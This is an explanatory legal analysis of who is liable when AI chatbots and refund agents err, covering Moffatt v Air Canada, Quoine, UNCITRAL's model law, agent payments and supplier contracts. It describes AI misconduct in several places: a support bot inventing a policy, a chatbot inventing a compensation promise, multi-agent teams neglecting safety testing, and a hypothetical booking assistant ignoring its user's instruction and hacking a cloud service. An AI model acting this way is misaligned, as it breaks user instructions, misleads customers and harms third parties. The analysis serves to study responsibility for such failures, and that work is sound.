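The Air Canada decision has little weight as precedent. It doesn't bind courts in other countries, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The airline didn't say what kind of chatbot it used, so the tribunal never examined how much testing reasonable care required. The chatbot also only gave information, whereas a refund agent grants and refuses claims. The closest rulings on software that took actions concern older automated systems, including a cryptocurrency trading program in Singapore and Denmark's system for tax refunds.

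### Four separate questions

Companies often respond to a chatbot's mistake by denying that it had authority to commit them. An analysis of chatbot errors on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, points out that this settles only part of the matter. A customer's claim can raise four questions, each with its own answer:

- **Did the statement or action bind the company?** This depends on authority and on the law of contract.
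- **Did it mislead the customer?** A statement that binds nobody can still cause a loss, as Air Canada's chatbot did.
- **Did it breach a right that the customer has by statute?** Such a right doesn't depend on what the agent wrote.
- **Must the company put it right?** It may have to investigate, correct its records and look for other customers with the same problem, even if the first customer has no claim for damages.

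In April 2025, the support bot at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, told a developer that each subscription covered only one device, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Cursor had no such policy. The bot's answer was unlikely to change the terms of existing subscriptions, but a customer who bought a second subscription because of it could say that the company had misled them. A co-founder publicly corrected the error after the invented rule had spread online.

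An agent can also cause harm by failing to recognise the significance of a message. The Mondaq analysis gives the example of a bank customer who types "I dispute this transaction" into a chat. The message may start a legal process, but the bot may reply politely and never send it to the people who handle disputes.

The headphones customer has the same problem. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a buyer generally has 30 days to reject faulty goods and get a full refund. The buyer only has to make the rejection clear to the seller. On day 24, the customer wrote that the headphones had stopped working and were no longer wanted, and asked to send them back. If that was clear enough, the customer rejected the headphones in time, even though the agent filed the message as a change of mind.

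### Actual and apparent authority

In the law of agency, an agent is a person who can make commitments for someone else, the principal. Actual authority is the power the principal has given the agent. Apparent authority is the power that the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to believe the agent has. In English law, an outsider can rely on apparent authority only if the appearance comes from the principal, not just from the agent's own claims, and the outsider doesn't know it is false.

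Suppose a retailer employs a manager at a desk marked "Refunds" and privately tells her never to agree to more than £150. She agrees to refund £210 for a coffee machine. She had no actual authority to do so, but the retailer would probably be bound because it put her at the desk and the customer couldn't have known about the limit.

Agency law doesn't fit computer programs exactly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. IMDA's working group on legal responsibility briefly considered using agency rules for AI, then concentrated on contract and negligence. A court may therefore treat a program's message as the company's own without deciding whether the program had authority, as the Canadian tribunal did. It would still have to ask what the customer could reasonably believe.

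The retailer's conduct gives customers good reason to believe that the refund agent has the authority to grant refunds. The retailer puts its name on the chat window, invites customers to ask for refunds there and often pays them within a minute. Customers do not see the agent's £150 limit, so if the agent promises a customer £210, the customer may be able to hold the retailer to that promise.

The customer's position is much weaker if the retailer clearly states beside the chat that an employee must approve refunds over £150. It is also weak if the agent's promise is absurd, such as £5,000 for a kettle, or if the customer obtained it by pretending that a manager had agreed. A general warning that answers may contain errors protects the retailer less. The Mondaq analysis argues that such a warning carries less weight when the company gives the chatbot access to customers' accounts, lets it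 answer without qualification and makes staff hard to reach. A limit on the agent doesn't reduce what the retailer owes for faulty goods, even if the customer knows about the limit.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act largely prevents a retailer from arguing that it never agreed to something its software did overnight. Every state except New York has adopted some form of this 1999 model statute. It defines an electronic agent as a program that initiates actions or responds to messages without a person's review. Under the Act, two such agents can make a contract even if nobody was aware of what they did or the terms they reached, and an agent can also make one with a human customer.

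The Act's drafters had simpler programs in mind, but they anticipated in the official comments that electronic agents might one day act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. The Act also protects people who make a mistake when dealing with a machine. Someone who types 10 instead of 1 can cancel the order if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must report the error promptly, return what arrived and not have benefited from the goods.

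The UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 that addresses unpredictable systems directly. It has legal force only where a country enacts it. Four of its articles matter most for a refund agent:

- Article 5 prevents a party from denying a contract's validity solely because no person reviewed the system's action.
- Article 7 attributes the action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this.
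- Article 8, which is optional, stops the other party from relying on an action if two conditions hold: the system's user could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.
- Article 10 prevents a party from escaping the consequences of breaking a law solely because it used an automated system.

UNCITRAL's Model Law covers the performance of a contract as well as its formation. UNCITRAL's guide treats exercising agreed remedies as part of performance, so the law could cover a refund. According to the guide, the drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because it might suggest that automated systems have a will of their own. The guide also says that the Model Law applies to consumer transactions but does not override consumer-protection law, so a customer in a country that adopts it keeps the right to reject faulty goods.

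### Quoine and the problem of mistake

If a machine's actions bind its user, the user will sometimes want to escape an obviously mistaken deal. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using its own software. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine cut its system off from outside market prices. The exchange ran short of orders, and B2C2's program defaulted to a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. Quoine's system automatically bought ether for two customers in 13 trades at about that price, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

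Under English and Singapore law, a court can undo a contract for unilateral mistake, where one party is mistaken about a term and the other knows it. But no one on either side knew about these trades when they happened. Four of the five judges held that the court should look at what the programmer of B2C2's software knew, from the time of programming until the trades. The test was whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he acted to take advantage of that. He had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 from unexpected events, so the contracts stood. The majority also thought the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about a term of the contract.

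The dissenting judge, Lord Mance, asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. B2C2's director had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

The majority relied on both programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. A programmer who writes "offer 10 bitcoin" has chosen that price, but nobody makes such a choice for a language model. Suppose a retailer's agent mistakenly offers the £84 headphones for £8.40, and a customer's AI agent, told only to find good headphones, buys ten pairs. The company that trained the customer's model knew nothing about this shop, and the customer didn't know the price. Under the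 majority's test there is probably no guilty knowledge, so the retailer has to supply the headphones.

IMDA's working group saw this difficulty and left open whether the test applies to AI agents. The test can still work in some cases. A customer who tells an agent to look for pricing errors has the necessary knowledge. So does a customer who notices that the agent keeps exploiting such errors and leaves it running, because the majority's test includes what the operator learns before the contract. The customer's agent might also write "this price is probably an error" in its reasoning before it buys. It is not obvious that this sentence counts under the majority's test, because no person read it, and such reasoning is an unreliable guide to why a model acted.

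Lord Mance's test is easier to apply to a language model because it doesn't require anyone to have planned the result but, as IMDA notes, it makes contracts less certain. Every reasonable trader would see an error in a price 250 times the market rate, but a price of £8.40 might be a clearance offer. The test would also be harder to adopt in England, where *Quoine* is persuasive but not binding, and most authority is against giving courts a general power to undo a contract for unilateral mistake on grounds of fairness.

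### A wrongful refusal

Almost none of this law is needed to resolve the headphones refusal. The customer's right comes from the sale and the Consumer Rights Act, and the retailer can't shorten it with a 14-day rule or remove it by sending a mistaken message. The customer doesn't have to show that the retailer was careless, because a seller is liable for faulty goods however careful it was.

The customer complains on day 45, three weeks after the refusal, and the retailer could argue that this is too late for a full refund. The outcome would then depend on the message of day 24. A judge who found that message too vague to count as a rejection might limit the customer to a repair or replacement at first.

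The customer may also have to show that the fault was present at delivery. The Act presumes this when a fault appears within six months, but the presumption applies only to repairs, replacements and the remedies that follow them, not to the 30-day right to reject. If headphones stop working after 24 days of normal use, that alone is fairly good evidence that the fault was present at delivery.

Misrepresentation fits this case less well than it fitted Moffatt's. In English law, an actionable misrepresentation is a false statement that induces someone to enter a contract, according to the New Law Journal. The agent said the retailer couldn't offer a refund only after the sale. That statement could matter if it caused a separate loss, such as a £30 repair the customer paid for because of it. The customer would then probably have to claim for negligent misstatement and show that the retailer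 hadn't taken reasonable care.

### An excessive refund

Suppose the agent correctly accepts the fault but refunds £148 for the £84 headphones, and the gate doesn't yet compare refunds with the price. The retailer wants the extra £64 back.

English law generally allows someone who pays money by mistake to recover it, even if the mistake was careless. The customer has a defence if they spent the money in good faith in a way they otherwise wouldn't have. A customer who saw £148 arrive for £84 headphones would find it hard to claim good faith, but one who received £90 could easily have missed the extra £6. No employee made the mistake, so the retailer would have to prove from its policy and the audit trail that it meant to refund only the price.

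The retailer's position is worse if the agent offered £148 to settle a complaint and the customer accepted. That is a contract, and the retailer needs a reason to undo it. Since the customer is human, a court can ask what the customer knew rather than what a programmer knew. Where Article 8 of the Model Law applies, the retailer would also have to show that it couldn't reasonably have expected the agent's offer, which may be difficult. Some members of IMDA's group argued that anyone who uses an AI agent can foresee that it will sometimes do unforeseen things.

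If the customer lied to get the money, the retailer might claim for fraud. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Dechert, describes a much larger claim of this kind that failed. Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, had paid out about £1.4 billion on 4,170 applications for refunds of dividend tax, and brought claims in the English courts against some of those involved. To prove fraudulent misrepresentation, it had to show that it had relied on false statements in the applications. Its largely automated system paid once an application arrived in the correct form, and the court held that the system hadn't been misled into paying. The Court of Appeal will hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027.

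The retailer has a better argument than SKAT had, because its agent bases its decision on what the customer writes. The audit trail would have to show that the agent received the words "stopped working", classified the claim as a fault because of them, and would otherwise have refused it. If the agent paid every claim under £100 whatever the customer wrote, the lie would not have affected the decision.

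### A promise the agent had no power to make

A retailer's refund agent might refund £84 and add, "We'll send you a £60 voucher for the inconvenience", although the retailer's policy doesn't allow vouchers. The customer could reasonably believe that a refund agent can offer one, so lack of authority may not be the retailer's best defence. In English law, a simple promise generally isn't enforceable unless the other side gives something in return. The retailer probably owes the voucher if the agent offered it in exchange for dropping a complaint and the customer agreed, but probably not if the customer gave nothing in return.

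A promise made before the sale is more dangerous. If the agent tells a shopper they can return any headphones within 60 days for any reason, and the shopper buys a pair because of that, the promise may become part of the contract. If it doesn't, the shopper may have a claim for misrepresentation, much like Moffatt's.

A Chinese court reached a different result for a general-purpose AI service. A user surnamed Liang asked it about university admissions in June 2025, and it gave wrong information about a campus. It insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, even telling him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, for 9,999 yuan, and lost. The court gave four reasons why the promise didn't bind the provider, according to HK01's *中國首例｜AI稱提供錯誤信息可賠10萬 男子提告平台求賠償被駁回*, a Hong Kong news report:

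1. An AI isn't a legal person and can't act as a messenger, agent or representative.
2. The provider hadn't used the model to set or communicate its own intentions.
3. Social attitudes and trading customs didn't make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
4. The provider had never indicated that it was willing to be bound by what the model generated.

The court also rejected the claim that the provider was at fault. The provider had displayed prominent warnings and used technical measures to improve accuracy, and Liang had no evidence of a loss. Neither side appealed. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* concludes that AI providers aren't bound by promises their systems invent.

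That conclusion doesn't extend easily to a retailer, because only the first of the four reasons is about AI in general. A retailer does use its agent to communicate its refund decisions, customers have good reason to rely on those decisions, and the retailer shows that it is willing to be bound each time it pays a refund. A promise to pay £100,000 for a wrong answer would still not bind the retailer, because no customer could reasonably believe it.

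### When the customer also sends an agent

Customers increasingly have their own AI agents, which can shop, complain and accept offers for them. Under both the US Act and the Model Law, a customer's agent and a business's agent can make a contract with each other, and each side is answerable for its own agent.

A personal assistant's mistake can hurt the customer. Suppose the headphones customer tells their assistant, "These have died, get my money back", and the assistant writes to the retailer that its user "no longer wants the item". The retailer's agent refuses the claim, which is correct on the information it has. The customer still has the rights that come with faulty goods, but hasn't clearly rejected the headphones for a fault. If the misunderstanding is discovered after day 30, the customer may have lost the right to a full refund. The assistant might also accept £20 to settle the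 claim, which could bind the customer even though £84 was due.

The retailer can reduce these problems by asking the customer's agent directly whether the item is faulty, then asking the customer to confirm the answer and any settlement. It should also keep the agent's messages word for word. The agent may have a different record, and the retailer will need to show what it received if the two sides later disagree.

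### When a payment by the customer's agent is authorised

If a customer's agent buys the wrong headphones, the customer may tell the bank that the payment was unauthorised. US rules treat this claim differently for debit and credit cards, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq about payments by AI agents.

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. If a consumer gives someone the means to make payments, the bank can treat those payments as authorised, even when they go beyond what the consumer wanted, until the consumer tells the bank that the permission has ended. The regulation refers to a person who receives the card or password. An AI agent isn't a person, but the company that runs it could count as one. The briefing treats human and AI agents alike.

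Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This arguably includes an agent that exceeded its instructions. The customer can still dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, and a customer who simply dislikes the agent's choice may be tempted to claim one of these grounds. If the dispute succeeds, the shop usually bears the loss rather than the bank.

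According to the analysis of chatbot errors, a consumer can start a bank's error process under Regulation E by speaking or writing to the bank. Regulation Z generally requires formal notice of a billing error to be in writing, sent to the address the lender has chosen, and received within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. A message to the lender's chatbot may not count as formal notice, even if the bot replies that it has opened a dispute.

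These rules protect the bank more than the customer, who may turn to the company that supplied the agent. In the briefing's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves only one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The customer never mentioned connection times, but could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition. Neither regulation settles that dispute. The result depends on what the customer asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

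Card networks have begun to require such records. Visa requires companies that let users pay through AI agents to register with it, verify the user's identity and instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep the details of each transaction. According to the briefing, Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance. A company that follows a network's rules avoids the network's penalties, but a customer can still claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

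A signed mandate is one way to produce this proof. It is a record of the customer's instruction with a digital signature from the customer's device, which would reveal any later change. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses three kinds, and a purchase of headphones shows how they work:

1. If the customer won't be present at the purchase, they sign an intent mandate in advance, such as "black wireless headphones, no more than £90, by Friday".
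2. The agent finds a pair for £84, and the shop signs the exact contents and price of the basket.
3. If the customer is present, they review the basket and sign it too, which creates a cart mandate. If not, the intent mandate takes its place.
4. A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an AI agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

If the agent pays £120, the intent mandate shows that it exceeded its instructions. If it buys an £84 pair that doesn't fit the customer's phone, the mandate doesn't help, because the customer never mentioned the phone. The signature also can't show that the customer read the basket before approving it. A cart mandate is better evidence than an intent mandate, but it requires the customer to do some of the work the agent was supposed to take over.

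### Whether existing law is enough

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the statement's conclusion that English law can largely handle such harm without special rules on AI liability. The statement is not binding, but English courts may find it persuasive.

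The argument for this view is that the law of contract, negligence and misrepresentation already applies to whatever tools a business uses. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that under the statement, a company may be liable for a chatbot's negligent or even fraudulent misstatement if the chatbot made it on the company's behalf or the company adopted it. Most of IMDA's group also thought the common law could deal with many cases. An agent's unpredictable behaviour doesn't always rule out a negligence claim, because liability generally depends on whether the company could foresee the type of harm, not the exact way it happened. For example, a retailer can foresee that a refund agent will cost some customers money, even if it can't predict which sentence the agent will misread.

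The main objection is that a customer may have a good claim but be unable to prove it. Some members of IMDA's group thought that AI agents made proof harder than any earlier technology had, because the cause of a failure may lie in the training data, the instructions or the customer's own words. Others replied that courts have always dealt with complicated evidence.

How hard a claim is to prove depends heavily on the kind of claim. To get £84 back for faulty goods, the headphones customer needs proof of purchase, the delivery date, evidence of the fault and the message from day 24, but doesn't have to explain why the agent made its mistake. To recover the £30 repair cost for negligent misstatement, the customer would have to show that the retailer hadn't taken reasonable care, and the retailer holds the evidence of its testing, instructions and reviews.

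Even the simple claim can fail if the customer closed the chat without saving it. Moffatt had a screenshot, but without one the headphones customer might have only the retailer's record, and a poor record would give the reason for the return as "change of mind". Under the UK GDPR, the customer can ask for a copy of their personal data, which is normally free and should arrive within a month. The copy should include the messages and probably the classification, but not the retailer's test results.

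A court case may not produce much more evidence. The ordinary rules on disclosing documents don't apply to small claims in England and Wales, and each side usually sends only the documents it plans to rely on. A judge can order more or draw an adverse inference, which means assuming a party withheld evidence because it would have hurt its case. The Canadian tribunal did this when Air Canada provided no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 per flight before taxes and charges. It also rejected the airline's defence based on its contract terms because the airline never produced those terms.

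Few customers will go that far over £84. The barristers' magazine Counsel suggests that suing over a chatbot's negligent misstatement may be impractical, which would help explain why English courts have said so little about it. The view that existing law is enough is convincing as an account of the rules, but courts have hardly tested it on the small claims that refund agents produce in large numbers.

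IMDA's paper lists simpler dispute procedures and legal presumptions among the remedies worth studying. A presumption could work well for refunds. If a retailer couldn't produce the original chat, the court would assume that the customer's account of what they reported was true unless the retailer proved otherwise. This would give retailers that keep only the agent's classification a strong reason to keep fuller records, without disadvantaging those that already do.

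The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers defective products including software, lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a customer who is only owed a refund can't use it.

A retailer can solve much of the problem without a change in the law by emailing the customer the full conversation whenever it refuses a request. The headphones customer would then have proof of the words "stopped working" without having to ask for it.

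## Dividing responsibility among staff, suppliers and developers

The retailer owes the headphones customer £84 no matter who caused the mistake. After paying, it still has to decide which employee must fix the cause and whether a supplier should pay some of the cost. Both decisions are much easier if the retailer assigned the work before anything went wrong.

### Who owns what inside the company

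An owner is a named employee who decides how one part of the system works and must explain any failure in that part. In the sample record of the refusal, the head of customer service approved the agent's instructions and the head of payments approved the gate rules, but the "legal team" approved the returns policy. If the policy turns out to be unclear, each lawyer can assume that a colleague checked it, so the record should name one of them.

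The retailer could assign ownership as follows.

| Part | Example owner | What the owner decides |
|---|---|---|
| Operating boundary | Head of customer service | Which requests the agent settles alone, and the spending limits |
| Policy text | A named consumer lawyer | What the returns rules say, and whether the agent's instructions match them |
| Policy gate | Head of payments | How the software enforces the limits, and who may change it |
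| Audit trail | Head of information security | What the recorder keeps, for how long, and who can read it |
| Review of closed cases | Head of compliance | Which cases reviewers read, and what error rate is too high |
| Power to stop the agent | Duty manager on each shift | Whether to hold refusals, stop refunds or switch the agent off |

A small shop may have to give several of these jobs to one person, but some combinations are risky. If the head of customer service earns a bonus for a high resolution rate and also runs the reviews, finding wrongful refusals will cost them money. The person who approves the agent's instructions also should not control the log that shows who approved them.

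Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. A duty manager who notices a surge in refusals late on a Saturday should be able to send every refusal to staff without asking anyone. Even a false alarm would do fairly little harm compared with the wrongful refusals this could prevent. The retailer can require both the head of customer service and the head of compliance to agree before the agent restarts.

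One senior manager should be responsible for the whole arrangement, because problems can arise that no individual owner is responsible for. For example, the lawyer may write a correct rule on faulty goods that nobody copies into the agent's instructions.

### The moral crumple zone

A company can also name an owner mainly to have someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person protects the system's designers and its reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. Investigators put much of the early blame on the operators, but a light on the control panel had misled the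 operators. It showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close, and the valve had stuck open.

Suppose the retailer lists a supervisor, Priya, as responsible for the refund agent's decisions. The agent closes 1,000 cases a day, which gives her about 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Her screen shows "change of mind, 24 days, refused" but not the customer's message, and she can't reopen a case. If the retailer disciplines her for the headphones refusal, it punishes someone who had no realistic chance of preventing it, and a replacement would be no better able to prevent the next one.

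To prevent an error, an owner needs enough information to notice it, the authority to correct it, and time to do both before the harm is done. Even if Priya could read every message and overturn any refusal, she couldn't get through 1,000 cases. If she had only ten cases a day but saw only the agent's summary, she would approve the headphones refusal because the summary looks correct. If she could spot the error but not change the outcome, she could only complain.

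The retailer can fix this by changing her job. If it sends her only the refusals in which a customer mentions a fault, she has about 17 a day and nearly half an hour for each. If her screen also opens with the customer's message and she can grant the refund herself, it is fair to hold her responsible for those decisions. The head of payments, who owns the gate that runs the phrase search, is responsible for any fault claims the search fails to send her.

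### When several agents share a case

Responsibility can also lapse between software agents. A retailer might divide refunds among several agents, with one classifying the claim, another applying the policy and a third writing to the customer. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams like this behave as safely as a single agent built on the same model.

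In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it couldn't do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, and ran each arrangement about 30 times with each model.

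With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't assume that a team that behaves well on one task will behave well on another.

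The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This is good evidence for the explanation but not proof, because the researchers observed the behaviours instead of assigning them at random. The same behaviours explained the gap in the news task much less clearly.

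The best results came from making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, and having the project manager write a shared safety document at the start. Compared with an ordinary team, this combination raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points on average. The safety lead alone raised it by 26 points and the document alone by 15. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work or requiring them to report concerns to the manager.

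All five models were versions of Claude and none of the tasks involved serving customers, so a retailer shouldn't expect gains of the same size. But Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that awareness of the overall safety goal and authority to pursue it are what matter, which is close to the test for a human owner. In a team of refund agents, the lead could compare the customer's original message with the proposed outcome before the case closes. The lead in the study could change everything, but that would conflict with giving each agent only the permissions it needs, and a refund lead needs only the power to hold a case for an employee. Because the lead is software, a named person still has to own it.

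### Tracing the refusal to its cause

Once a reviewer finds the headphones refusal, the audit trail should show who can correct the cause. Four faults could have produced a similar message to the customer.

| Cause | What the records show | Who must correct it | Who may bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous policy text | The policy version in force has two rules that fit the customer's message | The owner of the policy text | The retailer, which wrote the policy |
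| Wrong date in the database | The order lookup returned a delivery date of 7 August, but the courier's record says 7 September | The manager of the order system, or the courier if it sent the wrong date | The retailer at first, then perhaps the courier or the software supplier |
| Model error despite clear rules | The customer reported a fault and the model received the rule on faulty goods, but the next entry is "change of mind" | The retailer, by holding such refusals and changing the agent; only the developer can retrain its model | Usually the retailer, because suppliers rarely promise accurate output |
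| Unannounced model change | Errors rise on a day when the retailer changed nothing, with or without a new version number | The supplier, by restoring the old model; the retailer, by holding refusals until then | Depends on what the contract requires the supplier to announce |

A mistake caused by an ambiguous policy can look like a model error. Suppose the policy gives customers 14 days to return "items they no longer want" and has a separate rule for faulty items. Both rules could apply to the headphones customer. To find the cause, the retailer can show the message and the policy to ten employees who don't know the outcome. If four of them choose the 14-day rule, the lawyer needs to rewrite the policy. If all ten choose the rule on faulty goods, the model probably made the mistake.

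With the wrong delivery date, the agent would calculate 55 days instead of 24. It might recognise the fault but refuse a full refund because the 30-day period for rejecting faulty goods appeared to have ended. All the retailer's records would be consistent with that refusal. A reviewer would discover the error only by checking the courier's record or asking the customer.

A model change is the hardest cause to establish. The sample record lists "release 6.1", but a supplier can change a model without renaming it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the response style of GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, in ChatGPT and in the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. OpenAI announced that update, but a retailer couldn't tell from an announcement about tone whether its agent would still interpret fault claims the same way.

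The retailer can check for such changes by giving the agent the same 100 fault claims every night. If the agent normally gets 2% of them wrong, ten or more errors would occur by chance on fewer than one night in 10,000. After a night with that many errors, the retailer should hold refusals and ask the supplier what changed.

Causes can also combine. An ambiguous policy may do no harm for a year, until a new model interprets it differently. The supplier can then blame the policy, while the lawyer blames the supplier. The retailer should correct the policy anyway, since it can do that itself, and argue about the cost afterwards.

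### What a supplier's contract covers

If the model caused the error, the retailer may expect the model's developer to pay. IMDA's working group on legal responsibility generally favoured dividing responsibility according to each company's control, information and closeness to the user. Only the developer can retrain the model, but it doesn't know the retailer's returns policy. Some members would therefore expect developers to deal with general faults and deployers to deal with faults specific to their use. Others wanted developers to take on more because they have the most control over the model. In practice, the division usually depends on the contract, which the developer usually writes.

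Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business use of its Claude models, provide the service and its output "as is", with no warranty that the output is accurate. The business is responsible for deciding whether the output suits its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". It must also tell its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. The Air Canada case suggests that such a warning may not protect a retailer. A shopper who asks whether the retailer will refund £84 has no obvious way to check the answer.

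The terms also prevent either side from recovering indirect losses, such as lost profits and goodwill, from the other, and cap other damages at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 30,000 cases a month and the model costs 5p a case. The retailer then pays £18,000 a year, the most it could recover. If the agent wrongly paid out £14,000 a day, which the £20,000 daily limit would allow, the loss would exceed £18,000 on the second day.

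The retailer might have little to claim for the wrongful refusals even without a cap. Its losses are the cost of rereading old refusals and contacting customers, and any business it loses because of the mistake, but the terms exclude lost business. The late refunds aren't a loss, because it owed customers that money from the start.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. Anthropic will defend a business against claims that its paid use of the service, or the resulting output, infringes someone's intellectual property, with several exceptions. This doesn't cover a customer's demand for a refund. In return, the business must defend Anthropic against claims related to data the business supplied or to its breaches of the usage rules. The 12-month cap doesn't apply to either indemnity, so the retailer could owe Anthropic more than it could recover from Anthropic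 for an ordinary model error.

If informal talks failed, a UK retailer would have to pursue its claim under Irish law before a single arbitrator in Dublin, which could easily cost more than £18,000. The position is worse for beta services, because Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for them to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower. A retailer therefore shouldn't use beta services for refunds.

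OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) likewise limit the indemnity for API output to intellectual property claims. Another section, on Dots (OpenAI's personal agents) and related features, states, "You are responsible for actions they take", and requires users to set limits and provide suitable oversight. OpenAI wrote that section for its own agents, so it may not apply to a refund agent that a retailer builds with the API. Still, both OpenAI and Anthropic leave it to the customer to supervise the work.

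#### Notice of changes

Developers give notice before they retire a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for most generally available models and three months for specialised versions, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. It may also act faster for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. On 30 September 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November.

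Sixty days is barely enough for the staged release described earlier, because collecting 3,000 cases from 5% of customers would take the whole period. A retailer that receives such a notice should immediately begin testing the replacement alongside its staff.

These promises cover retirement, not changes to a model that remains available. Under a May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, since replaced, OpenAI had to notify the customer by email if an update materially reduced the service's functionality, and the customer could then end the contract. Such a clause offers little protection against the headphones error, because a model can improve at most tasks while getting worse at recognising fault claims. It would be better to ask for a fixed model version, or for notice of every change that could affect the output.

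#### Access to logs

A supplier's records may be the only evidence of what a model received and produced. Anthropic lets businesses export their usage by model and by API key. These exports can help confirm which model an agent was using, but they don't show the reason for a particular refusal. For designated models, Anthropic's service terms allow it to keep inputs and outputs for safety reviews, even if it has agreed with the business not to retain them. This permission doesn't oblige Anthropic to keep evidence for the retailer, so the retailer should store its own copy of everything it sends to the model and receives back.

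Many retailers buy a finished agent from a software company and have no contract with the model's developer. They may have more room to negotiate with that company, which knows what the agent is for. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in its advice on IMDA's paper, recommends that contracts with AI suppliers cover unexpected behaviour as well as known risks. A retailer could ask for:

- a fixed model version, with 30 days' notice of any change
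- the full log of any disputed case within two working days, and all logs when the contract ends
- help with investigating errors, at the supplier's cost if the supplier caused them
- a cap based on the refunds the agent can make, instead of on the supplier's fees

If the software company agrees to a higher cap than the developer gave it, the company has to cover the difference itself. It will probably charge for that or refuse, and a small shop may have to accept the standard terms.

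### Negligence or strict liability

Contracts don't help someone who has no contract with the company at fault. IMDA's group considered two ways the law could handle such a person's claim. Under negligence, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care and this caused the harm. Under strict liability, it may have to pay even if it was careful.

The group tested both on an invented case. Alice asks her AI assistant to book a popular class that opens at midnight. She has told it to ask before taking any high-impact action. The document with her details is on a cloud service that is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks into the service's servers. This causes further disruption and exposes other people's files, and some of those people have their identities stolen. The assistant had reasoned that it would normally ask Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

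The victims would have trouble proving negligence. The company that supplied the assistant may not have owed them a duty of care, because it had no closer relationship with them than with anyone else whose files the assistant might have exposed. If it did, a court would have to decide how much testing and how many safeguards were reasonable. The cause might lie in the model's training, the assistant's design or Alice's instructions. The assistant's recorded reasoning is not reliable evidence, but if it is accurate, a better instruction from Alice would probably have made no difference, since the assistant ignored the one she gave.

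The victims would also have to show that the type of harm was foreseeable, and the group disagreed on this point. One view was that the usual rule would often be enough, since it doesn't require a company to foresee how the harm comes about. A company running a trading agent might not expect it to steal from other users' accounts, but it can expect financial losses from bad trades. The members who treated unpredictability as foreseeable in itself went further, arguing that anyone who builds or uses an agent has accepted the risk, particularly if they chose to give it a lot of freedom.

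That last argument is too broad. "Something unexpected may happen" doesn't describe a type of harm, and if it were enough, foreseeability would no longer limit liability. Foreseeability is a real problem in Alice's case, because few people would expect a booking assistant to cause identity theft. It is much less of a problem for a refund agent, whose likely harms are easy to predict.

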